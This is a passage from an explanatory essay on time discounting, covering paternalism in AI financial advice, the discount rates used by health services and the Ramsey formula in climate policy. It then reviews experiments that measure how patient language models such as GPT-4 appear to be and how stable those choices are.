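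Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do. One of the simplest is that a person wants exactly what she does, and the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex. Reversing both the goals and the planner in an explanation also gives another that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from watching them.

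In practice, people share many of these assumptions, so nobody believes that the smoker hates cigarettes and always picks the wrong means of avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But people agree least about whether a habit is a weakness or a preference, which is where an adviser most needs agreement.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically doesn't solve the problem either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a woman who values a gym membership at −1, a workout at −16 and its later benefit at 30. She divides each value by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, the workout is worth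 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she skips it and has wasted the fee.

Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that if someone discounts in any other way, even unlimited observation generally reveals too little about her goals to identify the best course of action. It is also unclear whether "best" means best by her judgement before joining or after. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems with a duty to act in a user's interests, notes that a designer has to assume a discount rate or estimate it along with the user's goals.

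### The paternalism objection

A second smoker might get 8 units of relief from each cigarette, with the same 6 units of later harm. She would smoke even with β at 1. Both smokers get through a packet a day, so they look the same from the outside. An adviser that treats every smoker's habit as a lapse will keep pressing the second smoker to give up something she has thought about and chosen.

The core of the paternalism objection is that an adviser who may override a user's choice in favour of what she would choose on reflection can treat any disagreement as a sign of bias. The preferences it attributes to her on reflection may be the opinions of the company that trained the model. With millions of users, that company's idea of a sensible life could gain a lot of influence.

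Societies accept some paternalism about how people weigh the present against the future. Ericson and Laibson cite state pensions and compulsory schooling, though they add that voters may want such rules to restrain other people rather than themselves. Advice is much milder than a law because the user can ignore it, but this justification is weaker when the adviser moves money on her behalf.

The best reply to the objection is that a chatbot can find out with one question whether a smoker wants to quit, whereas Alice's observer could see only her route. If the second smoker says that she knows the risks and enjoys smoking, the adviser can answer her question and leave the matter there. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that correcting inconsistent plans may be a proper role for an adviser, and that role is much easier to defend when the user has asked for the help.

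Her answer is still imperfect evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form a preference while being asked about it. In a classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. A chatbot biases a user's reply if it asks either whether she wants to "secure her future" or whether she wants to "enjoy life while she's young". Timing matters too, since a smoker may answer differently during a craving than after breakfast.

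People's efforts to restrain themselves are stronger evidence of a considered wish. Ericson and Laibson describe a study of Indian rickshaw drivers in which about a third gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week to receive payments only if they stayed sober, rather than unconditionally. Someone who does that presumably wants to drink less, but refusing such an offer doesn't show that a person lacks the wish. Most people in such experiments won't pay anything to restrict their own choices, perhaps because they expect to keep their resolutions or worry about an emergency.

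The user's considered wishes are therefore the best standard for a choice that mainly affects her, provided she states them herself. The adviser can use her past behaviour to work out what to ask about.

### What market rates and experts can settle

As Ramsey's point about borrowing implies, an adviser can sometimes use a market rate to settle a question without knowing how patient the user is. Suppose she can have £10,000 now or £15,000 in ten years, both adjusted for inflation. In June 2026, ten-year inflation-linked British government bonds paid about 1.7% a year above inflation. At that rate the later payment is worth about £12,700 today, so she should take it if she has savings to spend in the meantime. If she has no savings and can only borrow at 10% above inflation, the later payment is worth about £5,800 to her today, and she should take the £10,000.

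The right market rate varies from person to person because it depends on the interest she can actually earn or pay. She can use it to work out how much a sacrifice now will give her later, but not to decide how much comfort at 30 she should give up for comfort at 70.

Experts have a similar limit. A doctor can estimate how many years of life smoking is likely to cost, and a smoker who underestimates that number needs to hear it. But the doctor has no special knowledge of how much this patient should care about being well at 75 compared with being calm this afternoon. A rule such as "save 15% of your pay" combines a forecast of returns with a judgement about the saver's priorities, and experts are better placed to make only the forecast.

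### How health services discount a healthy year

Public bodies can't ask each person affected, so they adopt an official rate. Health services need one for cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares a treatment's cost with the health it produces. That health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life scaled down for illness or disability.

A prevention programme that costs £10,000 per person today and produces one extra QALY 30 years from now would cost about £28,100 per discounted QALY at a 3.5% discount rate, about £24,300 at 3% and about £15,600 at 1.5%. A drug that produced the QALY this year would cost £10,000 at any of these rates. A high rate therefore counts most heavily against prevention, including help with quitting smoking.

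Two British public bodies have discounted future health at different rates. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, judges whether treatments offer the health service in England good value. Consultation text for its methods manual specifies the same annual rate for costs and health effects, "currently 3.5%". The finance ministry's Green Book, a manual for assessing public projects, applied 3.5% to most costs and benefits but 1.5% to health. The argument for the lower rate was that extra money matters less to people as they grow richer, while a year of good health doesn't lose value in the same way.

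The independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years of nearly all projects, including health. Officials would convert each year's health gains into money before discounting them. If the value they put on health rises by 2% a year, discounting at 3% reduces the value of a future QALY by only about 1% a year, so abolishing the special rate for health needn't make future health count for less. The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

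The cut will not necessarily change how NICE judges drugs. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* records that, in a consultation on giving ministers power over NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, some people wanted ministers to be able to change its discount rate too. NICE can depart from its standard rate in special cases, but ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found no example of a committee agreeing to do so. ABPI represents drug companies, some of which would gain from a lower rate.

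A chatbot that advises on public health spending should be able to cite these figures. It shouldn't apply them to one smoker deciding whether to quit, because they reflect how a government compares uses of public money.

### The Ramsey formula and climate policy

With climate policy, even a user's most considered wishes about her own life can't settle the matter, because much of the damage will fall on people who aren't born yet. Economists usually build a social discount rate from the Ramsey formula:

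r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on money, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of someone's wellbeing simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar matters twice as much to someone with half the income if η = 1, and four times as much if η = 2. If our descendants will be richer, the term ηg reduces the weight of a dollar of damage to them.

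The best-known dispute about these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Stern set ρ at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and saw no other reason to give less weight to people who live later. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, chose parameters that made the discount rate match the returns people earn on investments.

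| Parameters | ρ | η | g | r | $1 million of damage in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's ρ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

Stern's value is about 53 times Nordhaus's. The last row shows that ρ explains only part of this difference, although people often describe it as a dispute over whether to care about future generations. Most of the gap in r comes from different assumptions about how rich those generations will be and how much less a benefit should count when it goes to richer people.

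Stern's defence, as Ericson and Laibson summarise it, is that market rates reflect private decisions and can't necessarily be used to answer an ethical question about society. The main argument for a market rate is that governments have other ways to help people in the future. If investments return 5.5% a year, $4,700 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century, so spending more than $4,700 now to prevent $1 million of damage then looks wasteful. But the investment only helps the victims if someone makes it, leaves it alone for 100 years and gives them the money.

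British practice falls between the two and also lowers the rate for more distant years. Before the cut, HM Treasury described a schedule of 3.5% for 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, under which the $1 million is worth about $51,000 today. Freeman and Groom's proposed schedule raises that to about $78,000. They also recommend a much lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, and note that climate economists have long used this reasoning. If a climate measure qualified, the $1 million would be worth about $339,000 today.

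Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is worth spending $60,000 today to prevent that $1 million of damage. The two amounts have the same present value at a discount rate of about 2.85%. If the chatbot recommends the spending on economic grounds, it has in effect used a lower rate, and if it calls the measure too expensive, a higher one. The chatbot may never mention discounting, and the user may not know that the answer depends on it. The measure would be too expensive under the old British schedule but worth the money under the proposed one.

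Other answers also imply a rate without stating it. An answer that simply adds up costs and benefits across the century uses a rate of zero, and one that counts damage only until 2050 gives no weight to anything later. Answers imply no rate if they reach no verdict or rest on something other than costs and benefits, such as a duty not to harm people. Auditors of chatbot answers on climate and health can therefore look for an implied rate, but they need to read the reasons as well as the verdict.

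### When the standards conflict

If the 29-year-old with $400 to spare each month saves $100 now at a 5% return above inflation, it will grow to about $579 by the time she is 65. If she discounts her later wellbeing by 2% a year, that $579 is worth about $280 to her today, so she should save the $100. At 6%, it is worth about $71, so she should spend the $100. The chatbot doesn't know her discount rate, and she probably doesn't either.

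It can still give her a useful answer. It can tell her that it has assumed a horizon of retirement at 65, which she may want to correct. It can then show what she should do at each rate, explain the difference as a choice between $100 of spending this month and $579 in her sixties, and ask which she would rather have. That question is much easier to answer than one about her discount rate, and she can answer it again in a few years if her priorities change.

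Freeman and Groom recommend the opposite for government. They want officials to use one rate for any given level of risk and length of project, and to stop testing how results change at other rates. This makes sense for a government, because departments competing for the same money could otherwise choose whichever rate favoured their own projects. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot talking to one person. But their advice for projects that span generations does suit a chatbot. They recommend showing the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A user who asks about climate policy could then see who bears the costs and who gets the benefits before anyone applies a rate.

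For many questions, the choice of discount rate doesn't change the answer. Paying off a credit card that charges 20% interest beats leaving the money in a savings account that earns 4%, whether the user discounts the future at 2% or 6%, and the chatbot can tell her so.

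## Choice experiments: how patient language models appear to be

Since 2023, researchers have given language models many thousands of choices between two sums of money, usually a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later. They use the answers to infer a discount rate, which shows how patient a person who answered the same way would be. Their findings seem to conflict. Two studies found GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, much less patient than people, while a third found it more patient. Most later models look patient, and some look more patient than survey respondents in almost every country.

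### Two OpenAI models and a thousand tokens

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked whether a chatbot could stand in for people in market research. They tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated March and June 2023. OpenAI has since replaced both several times, so the results describe older models.

The prompt told the model to assume that it was a survey participant paid in tokens, and to pick option 1 or option 2 without explaining. GPT sometimes replied that it was an AI and had no preferences, so the researchers wrote its agreement into the conversation. The model chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years later. The researchers set the larger number by applying a yearly interest rate of 5% to 200%, so the reward for waiting an extra year ranged from 50 tokens to 2,000. They asked the questions in 22 languages and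 swapped the order of the options half the time.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-4. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-3.5 is more patient, because it waited about equally often at every interest rate. With the language and delay held fixed, the size of the later reward had no measurable effect on its choices. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the date determines the choice and the amount matters only when the dates are the same. Even then, GPT-3.5 chose the larger amount only 74% of the time. No discount rate can describe these choices, because every discounting formula implies that a larger later reward makes waiting more attractive.

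GPT-4 did respond to the amounts. To estimate its discount rate, Goli and Singh assumed exponential discounting with some randomness. If S and L are the discounted values of the sooner and later rewards, the probability of choosing the sooner one is

P = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

where μ measures noise. With μ near zero, the model almost always takes whichever reward is worth more, and with a very large μ it picks almost at random. The researchers then looked for the discount rate and the μ that made the observed choices most likely.

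When asked in English about US dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4 had a discount rate of 119% a year. At that rate, $1,000 due in a year is worth $457 today. Human studies that used dollars had found rates of 4% to 30%, which make the same payment worth between $769 and $962. When asked in Danish about kroner, GPT-4 had a rate of 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two studies of Danes.

GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time when prompted in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian. Goli and Singh grouped the languages by whether their grammar usually requires a future tense, as English does and German doesn't, because some research has found that speakers of languages like German save more. GPT-4's estimated discount rate was 172–195% in the languages that don't require a future tense and 195–221% in those that do. This difference is much smaller than the one between Malay and Russian.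 GPT itself translated the prompts, so uneven translation may explain some of the variation. If GPT-4's advice varied in the same way, Russian and Malay speakers would receive different errors from the same model, which would weaken the premise that everyone who consults a model shares its mistakes.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain itself before choosing. It then took the later reward 34.5% of the time, more than twice as often as without this prompt, though its estimated discount rates were still above 120%. The explanations mentioned urgent needs, the chance to invest the tokens elsewhere and the risk that something would go wrong. Risk made up a larger share of the explanations as the delay grew. Part of what looked like a steep discount rate may therefore have been doubt that the payment would arrive rather than impatience. However, the explanations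 are weak evidence of what produced the choices, since a model can generate a plausible explanation for either option.

### The same version of GPT-4 with a $1,000 prize

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and eight other models of the period. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller amount now, typically in the form "$1000 in 1 month" or "$920 now". They asked each question 100 times. For each delay, they looked for the immediate sum at which the model switched from mostly waiting to mostly taking the smaller amount, and they fitted a hyperbolic curve to those sums.

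Each model first had to pass a competence test by valuing $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferring some money to none. Six of the nine failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 sometimes preferred $0 now to money later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment on which Ross and colleagues had based their design.

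This is probably the better of the two human comparisons, because the people and the models faced similar sums and delays. The comparison also makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's impatience to the artificial tokens. But Ross and colleagues go too far in calling the models irrational, since the researchers themselves acknowledge that there is no agreed rational discount rate.

### When GPT-4 looked more patient than people

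A 2025 replication of Thaler's 1981 experiment found the opposite. Thaler had asked people to imagine they had won some money and to name the amount they would want if they had to wait for it. The replication gave such questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, and compared their answers with people's. For a three-month wait, GPT-4's median discount rate was 115% a year, compared with 277% for people. GPT-4 was also more patient than people at other delays, and the four models differed significantly from one another.

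Those percentages assume continuous compounding, in which interest is added at every instant, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with Goli and Singh's yearly rates. Someone with a rate of 277% wants twice as much money for waiting three months, or $30 instead of a $15 prize, which was the median answer to Thaler's question. Someone with a rate of 115% wants a third more, or $20. Money that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, a return of 1,500%, while money that grows by a third every three months returns about 216% a year.

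GPT-4's answers implied a higher required return in the experiment that found it patient (216%) than in Goli and Singh's dollar questions, which found it impatient (119%). At the lower rate, its answer to Thaler's $15 question would have been about $18. The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they compare GPT-4 with different groups of people.

### Seven models and 53 countries

The models released in 2024 and early 2025 looked more patient again. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) gave 14 questions from an international survey to seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They ran each model in 100 separate sessions and compared its median answers with those of respondents in 53 countries. Newer models have replaced these too.

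Two questions were about what payment in one year, and what payment in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The models' median answers were $105 for one year and $259 for ten. Across all the countries and models together, the medians were $200 and $1,000.

An investment of $100 at 10% a year grows to $259.37 after ten years, so the $259 is a strong clue that at least some of the models worked out what the money could earn, even though the instructions had said that no calculation was needed. Their answers may therefore reflect an assumption about investment returns rather than great patience.

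Erdem and Ashok used the two answers to separate present bias (β) from steady discounting (δ). If X is the one-year amount and Y the ten-year amount, then 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y. Dividing one equation by the other gives

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9)

and β follows from the first equation. The median answers of $105 and $259 give a δ of about 0.90 and a β of about 1.05, which is slightly the opposite of present bias. For Gemini the researchers report a β of 1.13, which is what someone would get by asking for nothing extra after one year and $300 after ten.

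Erdem and Ashok take a β above 1 as a sign of poor reasoning. A more charitable explanation for the median answers is that they reflect the returns available over different periods. A savings account might pay 5% for a year, while shares held for a decade might return 10% a year. Someone who answered on that basis would be comparing investments sensibly, but the formula would still give a β above 1.

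They also report that four models had a δ above 1, which would mean valuing money more the longer it was delayed. This is hard to reconcile with their own table of results. A model can only have a δ above 1 if it asks for less money after ten years than after one, but the models' median answers were between $100 and $110 for one year and between $150 and $310 for ten. No combination of those answers gives a δ above about 0.97, so the claim looks like a mistake in calculation or labelling.

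The study found that the models' answers most resembled those of Tanzanians. This resemblance is poor evidence about patience, because the largest source of variation in the survey was a set of questions about lotteries.

### Patient compared with whom?

The disagreement over GPT-4 is easier to understand with the main results on one scale. The table shows the yearly return at which each group of people or models would choose to wait. The figures for the Kirby questionnaire come from each group's k over a 90-day delay. At k = 0.013, for instance, $100 now is worth as much as $217 in 90 days, and the table extends that rate of growth to a full year.

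| Who answered | Length of wait | Yearly return wanted |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary adults, Kirby questionnaire (1999) | 90 days | about 2,200% |
| Thaler's respondents, $15 prize (1981) | 3 months | 1,500% |
| GPT-4, replication of Thaler | 3 months | 216% |
| GPT-4, dollar questions, Goli and Singh | 1 month to 3 years | 119% |
| Most patient models, Kirby questionnaire (2026) | 90 days | about 73% |
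| People in dollar studies cited by Goli and Singh | similar to theirs | 4–30% |
| Median model, Erdem and Ashok | 1 year | 5% |

The human figures differ from one another far more than GPT-4's two figures do, which also affects the newer results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that several models discount about five to eight times less steeply than ordinary adults on the Kirby questionnaire, but even the most patient of those models would seem impatient compared with the people in the dollar studies.

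Stakes and delays explain much of the human variation. Few people would wait three months for an extra dollar on a $15 prize, because remembering to collect it is hardly worth it, but many would wait for an extra $70 on $1,000, even though the rate of return is about the same. GPT-4 may have varied its discount rate less than people do, which would make it look patient about small sums over a few months and impatient about larger ones over several years. This fits the two GPT-4 figures in the table, but it doesn't explain why the replication found GPT-4 more patient than people at other delays too.

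Inflation may help explain the difference. American prices were rising by more than 10% a year around the time of Thaler's experiment, so his respondents had good reason to ask for much more money if they had to wait a year or more. GPT-4 learned mostly from text written when inflation was much lower.

The format of the question probably matters too. Goli and Singh, and Ross and colleagues, had GPT-4 pick one of two sums, while Thaler's questions require an amount, which may encourage a model to calculate a fair return. But picking between two sums doesn't always make a model look impatient, since the models of 2026 looked patient compared with people on the Kirby questionnaire, which uses the same format. Instructions alone can also change the results considerably. Goli and Singh's step-by-step prompt more than doubled the share of choices for the later sum in the same version of GPT-4.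 Even the wording of the delay could have an effect. Mráz and Shenk wrote "in 365 days" rather than "in a year" where they could, because the second phrase brings in associations with the calendar.

We cannot tell from these studies how much each difference contributed, because they differed in wording, stakes, delays and human comparison group all at once, and OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4. A researcher could settle this by giving one model version both kinds of question, with the same sums and delays, and asking a new group of people the same questions. The test would be well worth running on current models, though a result for GPT-4 would now be mainly of historical interest.

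### A hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, examined the shape of the discount curve. In their estimates, Goli and Singh had assumed that GPT-4 discounted exponentially, while Ross and colleagues had assumed a hyperbolic curve.

The test offered a model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount at which the model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that amount is $2,000 for a one-year delay, a payment a year away keeps half its value. The researchers then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic formula better fit the curve of remaining value across all the delays.

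For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the hyperbolic formula fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. Across a range of models, the hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while the exponential formula fitted them worse. The researchers left out of their main analysis any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

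Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. The curve's shape does matter. If an exponential and a hyperbolic curve both halve the value of a payment after one year, the exponential one leaves 3% of the value after five years and the hyperbolic one leaves 17%. But the weight on the future also depends on the discount rate, k. A hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.01 per month leaves 63% of the value after five years, and one with a k of 1 per month leaves less than 2%. Since a model's choices could fit either curve perfectly, a larger model could be more hyperbolic than a smaller one and also less patient.

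The finding also doesn't establish that GPT-4o's preference would reverse as a payment came closer, because every question in the test included $1,000 now as an option. Testing for reversals requires a question that delays both payments. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes one, which offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. People show a reversal if they would wait the extra day here but wouldn't wait from today until tomorrow. The prompt presents this question as one of two scenarios and tells the model to treat them separately, but a model given both at once may still make its answers match. A person who resolves in January to save in February doesn't have both choices in view when February comes.

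### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a weakness in the earlier experiments. A model that always takes the earlier payment might be impatient or might be unable to compare the payments. Ross and colleagues tested competence by checking whether a model's answers were consistent, but a model can answer consistently by following a crude rule such as "always take the money now".

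Fish and colleagues report three numbers for each model. The first measures patience, or how the model trades off time against money when it chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The second measures how consistent its choices are with one another. The third measures its competence on a similar task that has a single, clearly stated goal and a right answer. They tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the newer ones generally scored higher on both consistency and competence. Changing the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on measured patience.

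This is the best evidence that a recent model's answers about money and time can form a consistent pattern, which GPT-3.5's answers in 2023 did not. A model needs consistent answers to steadily favor sooner or later rewards, but the pattern could favor either, and it could also match what a particular user wants.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had less encouraging results. It gave models a choice between a reward today and a later one of about $25, $55 or $85, the same range as the Kirby questionnaire, after a delay of 7 to 180 days. Most of the models' choices didn't follow normal discounting, in which people become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rises and the delay shrinks. Switching a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off also shifted its choices, much as GPT-4's choices shifted when Goli and Singh made it explain itself. This matters for advice because people use the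 same chatbots with reasoning on and off. The tests differ in their stakes, prompts and scoring, so it is too early to conclude from the high consistency scores in *EconEvals* that recent models in general are consistent.

Research on even newer models has looked at risk, and the results offer a hint about delay. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro consistently chose the bet with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff from taking the bet many times. They calculated it from the numbers in the question and ignored the fact that an extra dollar, or an extra unit of most goods, is worth less to someone who already has plenty. If these models treat delay in the same way, they will compare the return with an interest rate and look very patient about money. But Claude Opus 5 was much more cautious about risk than the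 others, and its caution varied with the subject. Since leading models differ on risk, there is no strong reason to expect them to agree about time.

### From a choice to a recommendation

A fitted discount rate can help predict a model's answers to similar questions, but it isn't evidence that the model wants money or minds waiting. It can also combine several different causes into one number. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates giving a later consequence little weight from failing to consider it at all, and also allows for a tendency to repeat the previous action and for occasional random slips. These causes would need different fixes in an adviser. A reminder to look further ahead might be enough for a model that overlooks a later cost, but not for one that considers the cost and gives it too little weight.

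Memorization is another possible cause. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the classic experiments but say they can't rule out that the models had learned the answers from published studies. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model why it had begun to wait for 20 cents once the sooner payment fell to 16, its explanation mentioned hyperbolic discounting. A model trained on this literature could reproduce a human discount curve regardless of what it would recommend to a user.

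Ross and colleagues compared choosing with advising, though only for gambles. They had GPT-4 answer as a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, and then had it advise people of those ages. It became slightly less averse to losses when it played a senior citizen, and also when it played a teenager. As an adviser, it recommended that senior citizens worry less about losses than teenagers and middle-aged people should, which is roughly the opposite of the usual advice to take fewer risks with savings near retirement. The experiment used only ten samples per question and a model from 2023, but it shows that a system's choices in a role can differ from its recommendations to someone in that role.

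Ross and colleagues' waiting game could also differ from real advice because its instructions told the model that it could not ask follow-up questions. A good adviser would want to know whether the client can pay her next rent bill before recommending $920 now or $1,000 in a month.

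## Tests of whether these preferences are stable

A model that looks patient on one list of questions can look impatient on the next. Researchers have tested how easily this happens by repeating or rewording a question, giving the model a role, swapping the order of the options, adding a deadline or altering the model's internal workings. Many of these changes shifted the answers, and a few reversed them. Some variation is to be expected, since people's choices vary too, as those of the Chinese teenagers about money and food showed. The important questions for advice are how large the variation is and what causes it.

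### Eight questions about 20 cents

Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by one cent per question to 13 cents. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait. The researchers imputed a discount factor from that number, which could range from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95 for the most patient.

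These factors appear to cover only the three weeks between the payments. Someone who starts waiting at question 2 prefers 20 cents later to 19 cents sooner, so the three-week delay reduces the payment's value to her by at most 5%. But losing 5% every three weeks would reduce the value of $100 due in a year to about $41, so anyone who values that $100 at more than $41 should also answer "2". Because the list can't distinguish a careful saver from someone who demands a 100% yearly return, it is mainly useful for detecting large changes.

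Some answers changed considerably even when the list stayed the same. DeepSeek's chatbot switched at question 7 the first time, which puts its factor between 0.70 and 0.75, and at question 5 the second time, which puts it between 0.80 and 0.85. When the researchers asked about the change, the chatbot replied that it had no stable internal state and had been estimating where a typical person would switch. Alibaba's Qwen3 moved from question 5 to question 4 and gave a similar explanation. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the list is a standard experiment and a chatbot has no use for money.

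The researchers then sent each model several hundred requests. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time, whatever the prompt said about the situation. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied so widely that the researchers compare these models to random number generators. Both results count as failures in the study, which aimed to find models that adapt to the user. Only the first would create a steady bias, because Grok-3 would push every user the same way while GPT-4o would push them in different directions.

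### Preference or obedience?

Mazyaki and colleagues also put various instructions before the list, including one to be future-oriented and one to be present-oriented. The discount factors under these two instructions could differ by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near that gap. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

This test measures instruction-following more than preference, because "be future-oriented" nearly states the expected answer. Grok-3's lack of change is just as hard to interpret, since it may reflect a firm preference or a stock reply.

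Other instructions made the expected answer less obvious. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured the sooner payment when told that they were living through a disaster, and the later one when told that they were finance ministers or to act as an AI. But wanting money sooner is sensible when supplies are running out, so the disaster result may show a reasonable response to new facts. A better test of preference would keep the facts the same and change only details that shouldn't affect the choice.

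An adviser that follows instructions is useful, because a user who says she wants to plan for the long term should get long-term advice. But a company that builds an app on a language model usually adds its own instructions, which the user never sees, and a sentence in them about living for today could shift the advice she gets.

None of the 12 models changed its answers when told it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues regard this as a gap in personalisation, but it may equally be the right response. The prompt gave no information about local prices or interest rates, so a model that answered less patiently when told it lived in Iran would have been relying on a stereotype.

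Playing a role can also move a model's answers in the expected direction but still leave them far from those of the people it is imitating. When Qwen3-4B answered the Kirby questionnaire as a heroin user, its discount rate, k, rose by a fairly realistic proportion but was still less than a third of the 0.013 found in adults who didn't use heroin.

### Holding out for a better job

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models on a decision that people actually face, whether to accept a job offer. The model plays an unemployed worker who gets one offer a day. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. If it refuses, it collects a daily benefit and sees a new offer the next day. A patient worker waits for a better wage.

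Let b be the benefit, w the wage in a future offer and R the lowest wage the worker will accept. Then

R − b = δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − R, 0)]

The left side is what the worker gives up today by refusing a job that pays R. The right side is the average improvement she can expect from the next offer, added up over every later day and discounted. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and offers average $150, with a standard deviation of $30. A worker with a daily discount factor δ of 0.2 will take anything above about $110. At 0.8 she holds out for about $149, and at 0.99 for about $194. The researchers inferred a model's δ from the offers it accepted. Their version also includes a daily chance of dying, which has the same effect as extra discounting.

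The average δ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the models. Even with the model and wording fixed, changing the wages and benefits typically produced estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. A real time preference shouldn't depend on the size of the benefit.

These figures probably don't measure patience. With a daily δ of 0.8, $100 due in 30 days would be worth 12 cents. The model's instructions were also to maximise its lifetime income, so it had no reason to discount future income except the risk of death. A low δ may simply mean that the model couldn't work out when to stop searching. The effect of model size supports this explanation. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), nearly always behaved as if it had a clear minimum wage it would accept, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model accepted almost anything.

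Cook and colleagues then rewrote the problem as a decision about when to sell a financial asset that pays a dividend. The dividend replaced the benefit and purchase offers replaced the wages, so the mathematics stayed the same. The table shows the δ that their regression implies for each wording, with the other features of the problem held fixed.

| Model | δ when selling an asset | δ when looking for a job |
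|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The models' ranking by patience also changes between tasks. OLMo 2 is the most patient model in the asset-sale task but the second least patient in the job-search task, while Mistral Small 3.1 moves from least patient to second most patient. Someone who used the asset-sale results to choose a patient adviser for a job search would therefore choose badly. The researchers suspect that some models recognised the job search as a famous economics problem and drew on what they had learned about it.

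Giving the models detailed roles made almost no difference to whether they chose to accept or wait. The researchers described fictional Americans, with details such as age, occupation and home town, and asked the models to answer as those people would. Differences between these characters explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in the models' decisions. For Gemma 3 the figure was 1%, although the same kind of role had explained about two-thirds of the variation in how generously it split a sum of money.

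All the models in the table are fairly small, and anyone can download them. Fish and colleagues tested leading models up to late 2025 and found that 36 changes to the prompt had little effect on measured patience. Some of the instability may therefore be a weakness of small models. But the task was still a choice between two payments after each change, so this result doesn't rule out a shift as large as the one between a job and an asset.

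### Step-by-step reasoning

With no role assigned, the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested on the Kirby questionnaire had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 to 0.0025, far below the human figure, which indicates much greater patience. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen3-4B became less patient and Qwen3-8B became more patient. Reasoning had made GPT-4 more willing to wait in Goli and Singh's experiment, but it evidently doesn't have that effect on every model.

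*Sparks of Rationality* raises a more basic doubt about the smaller model. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the later payment as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))

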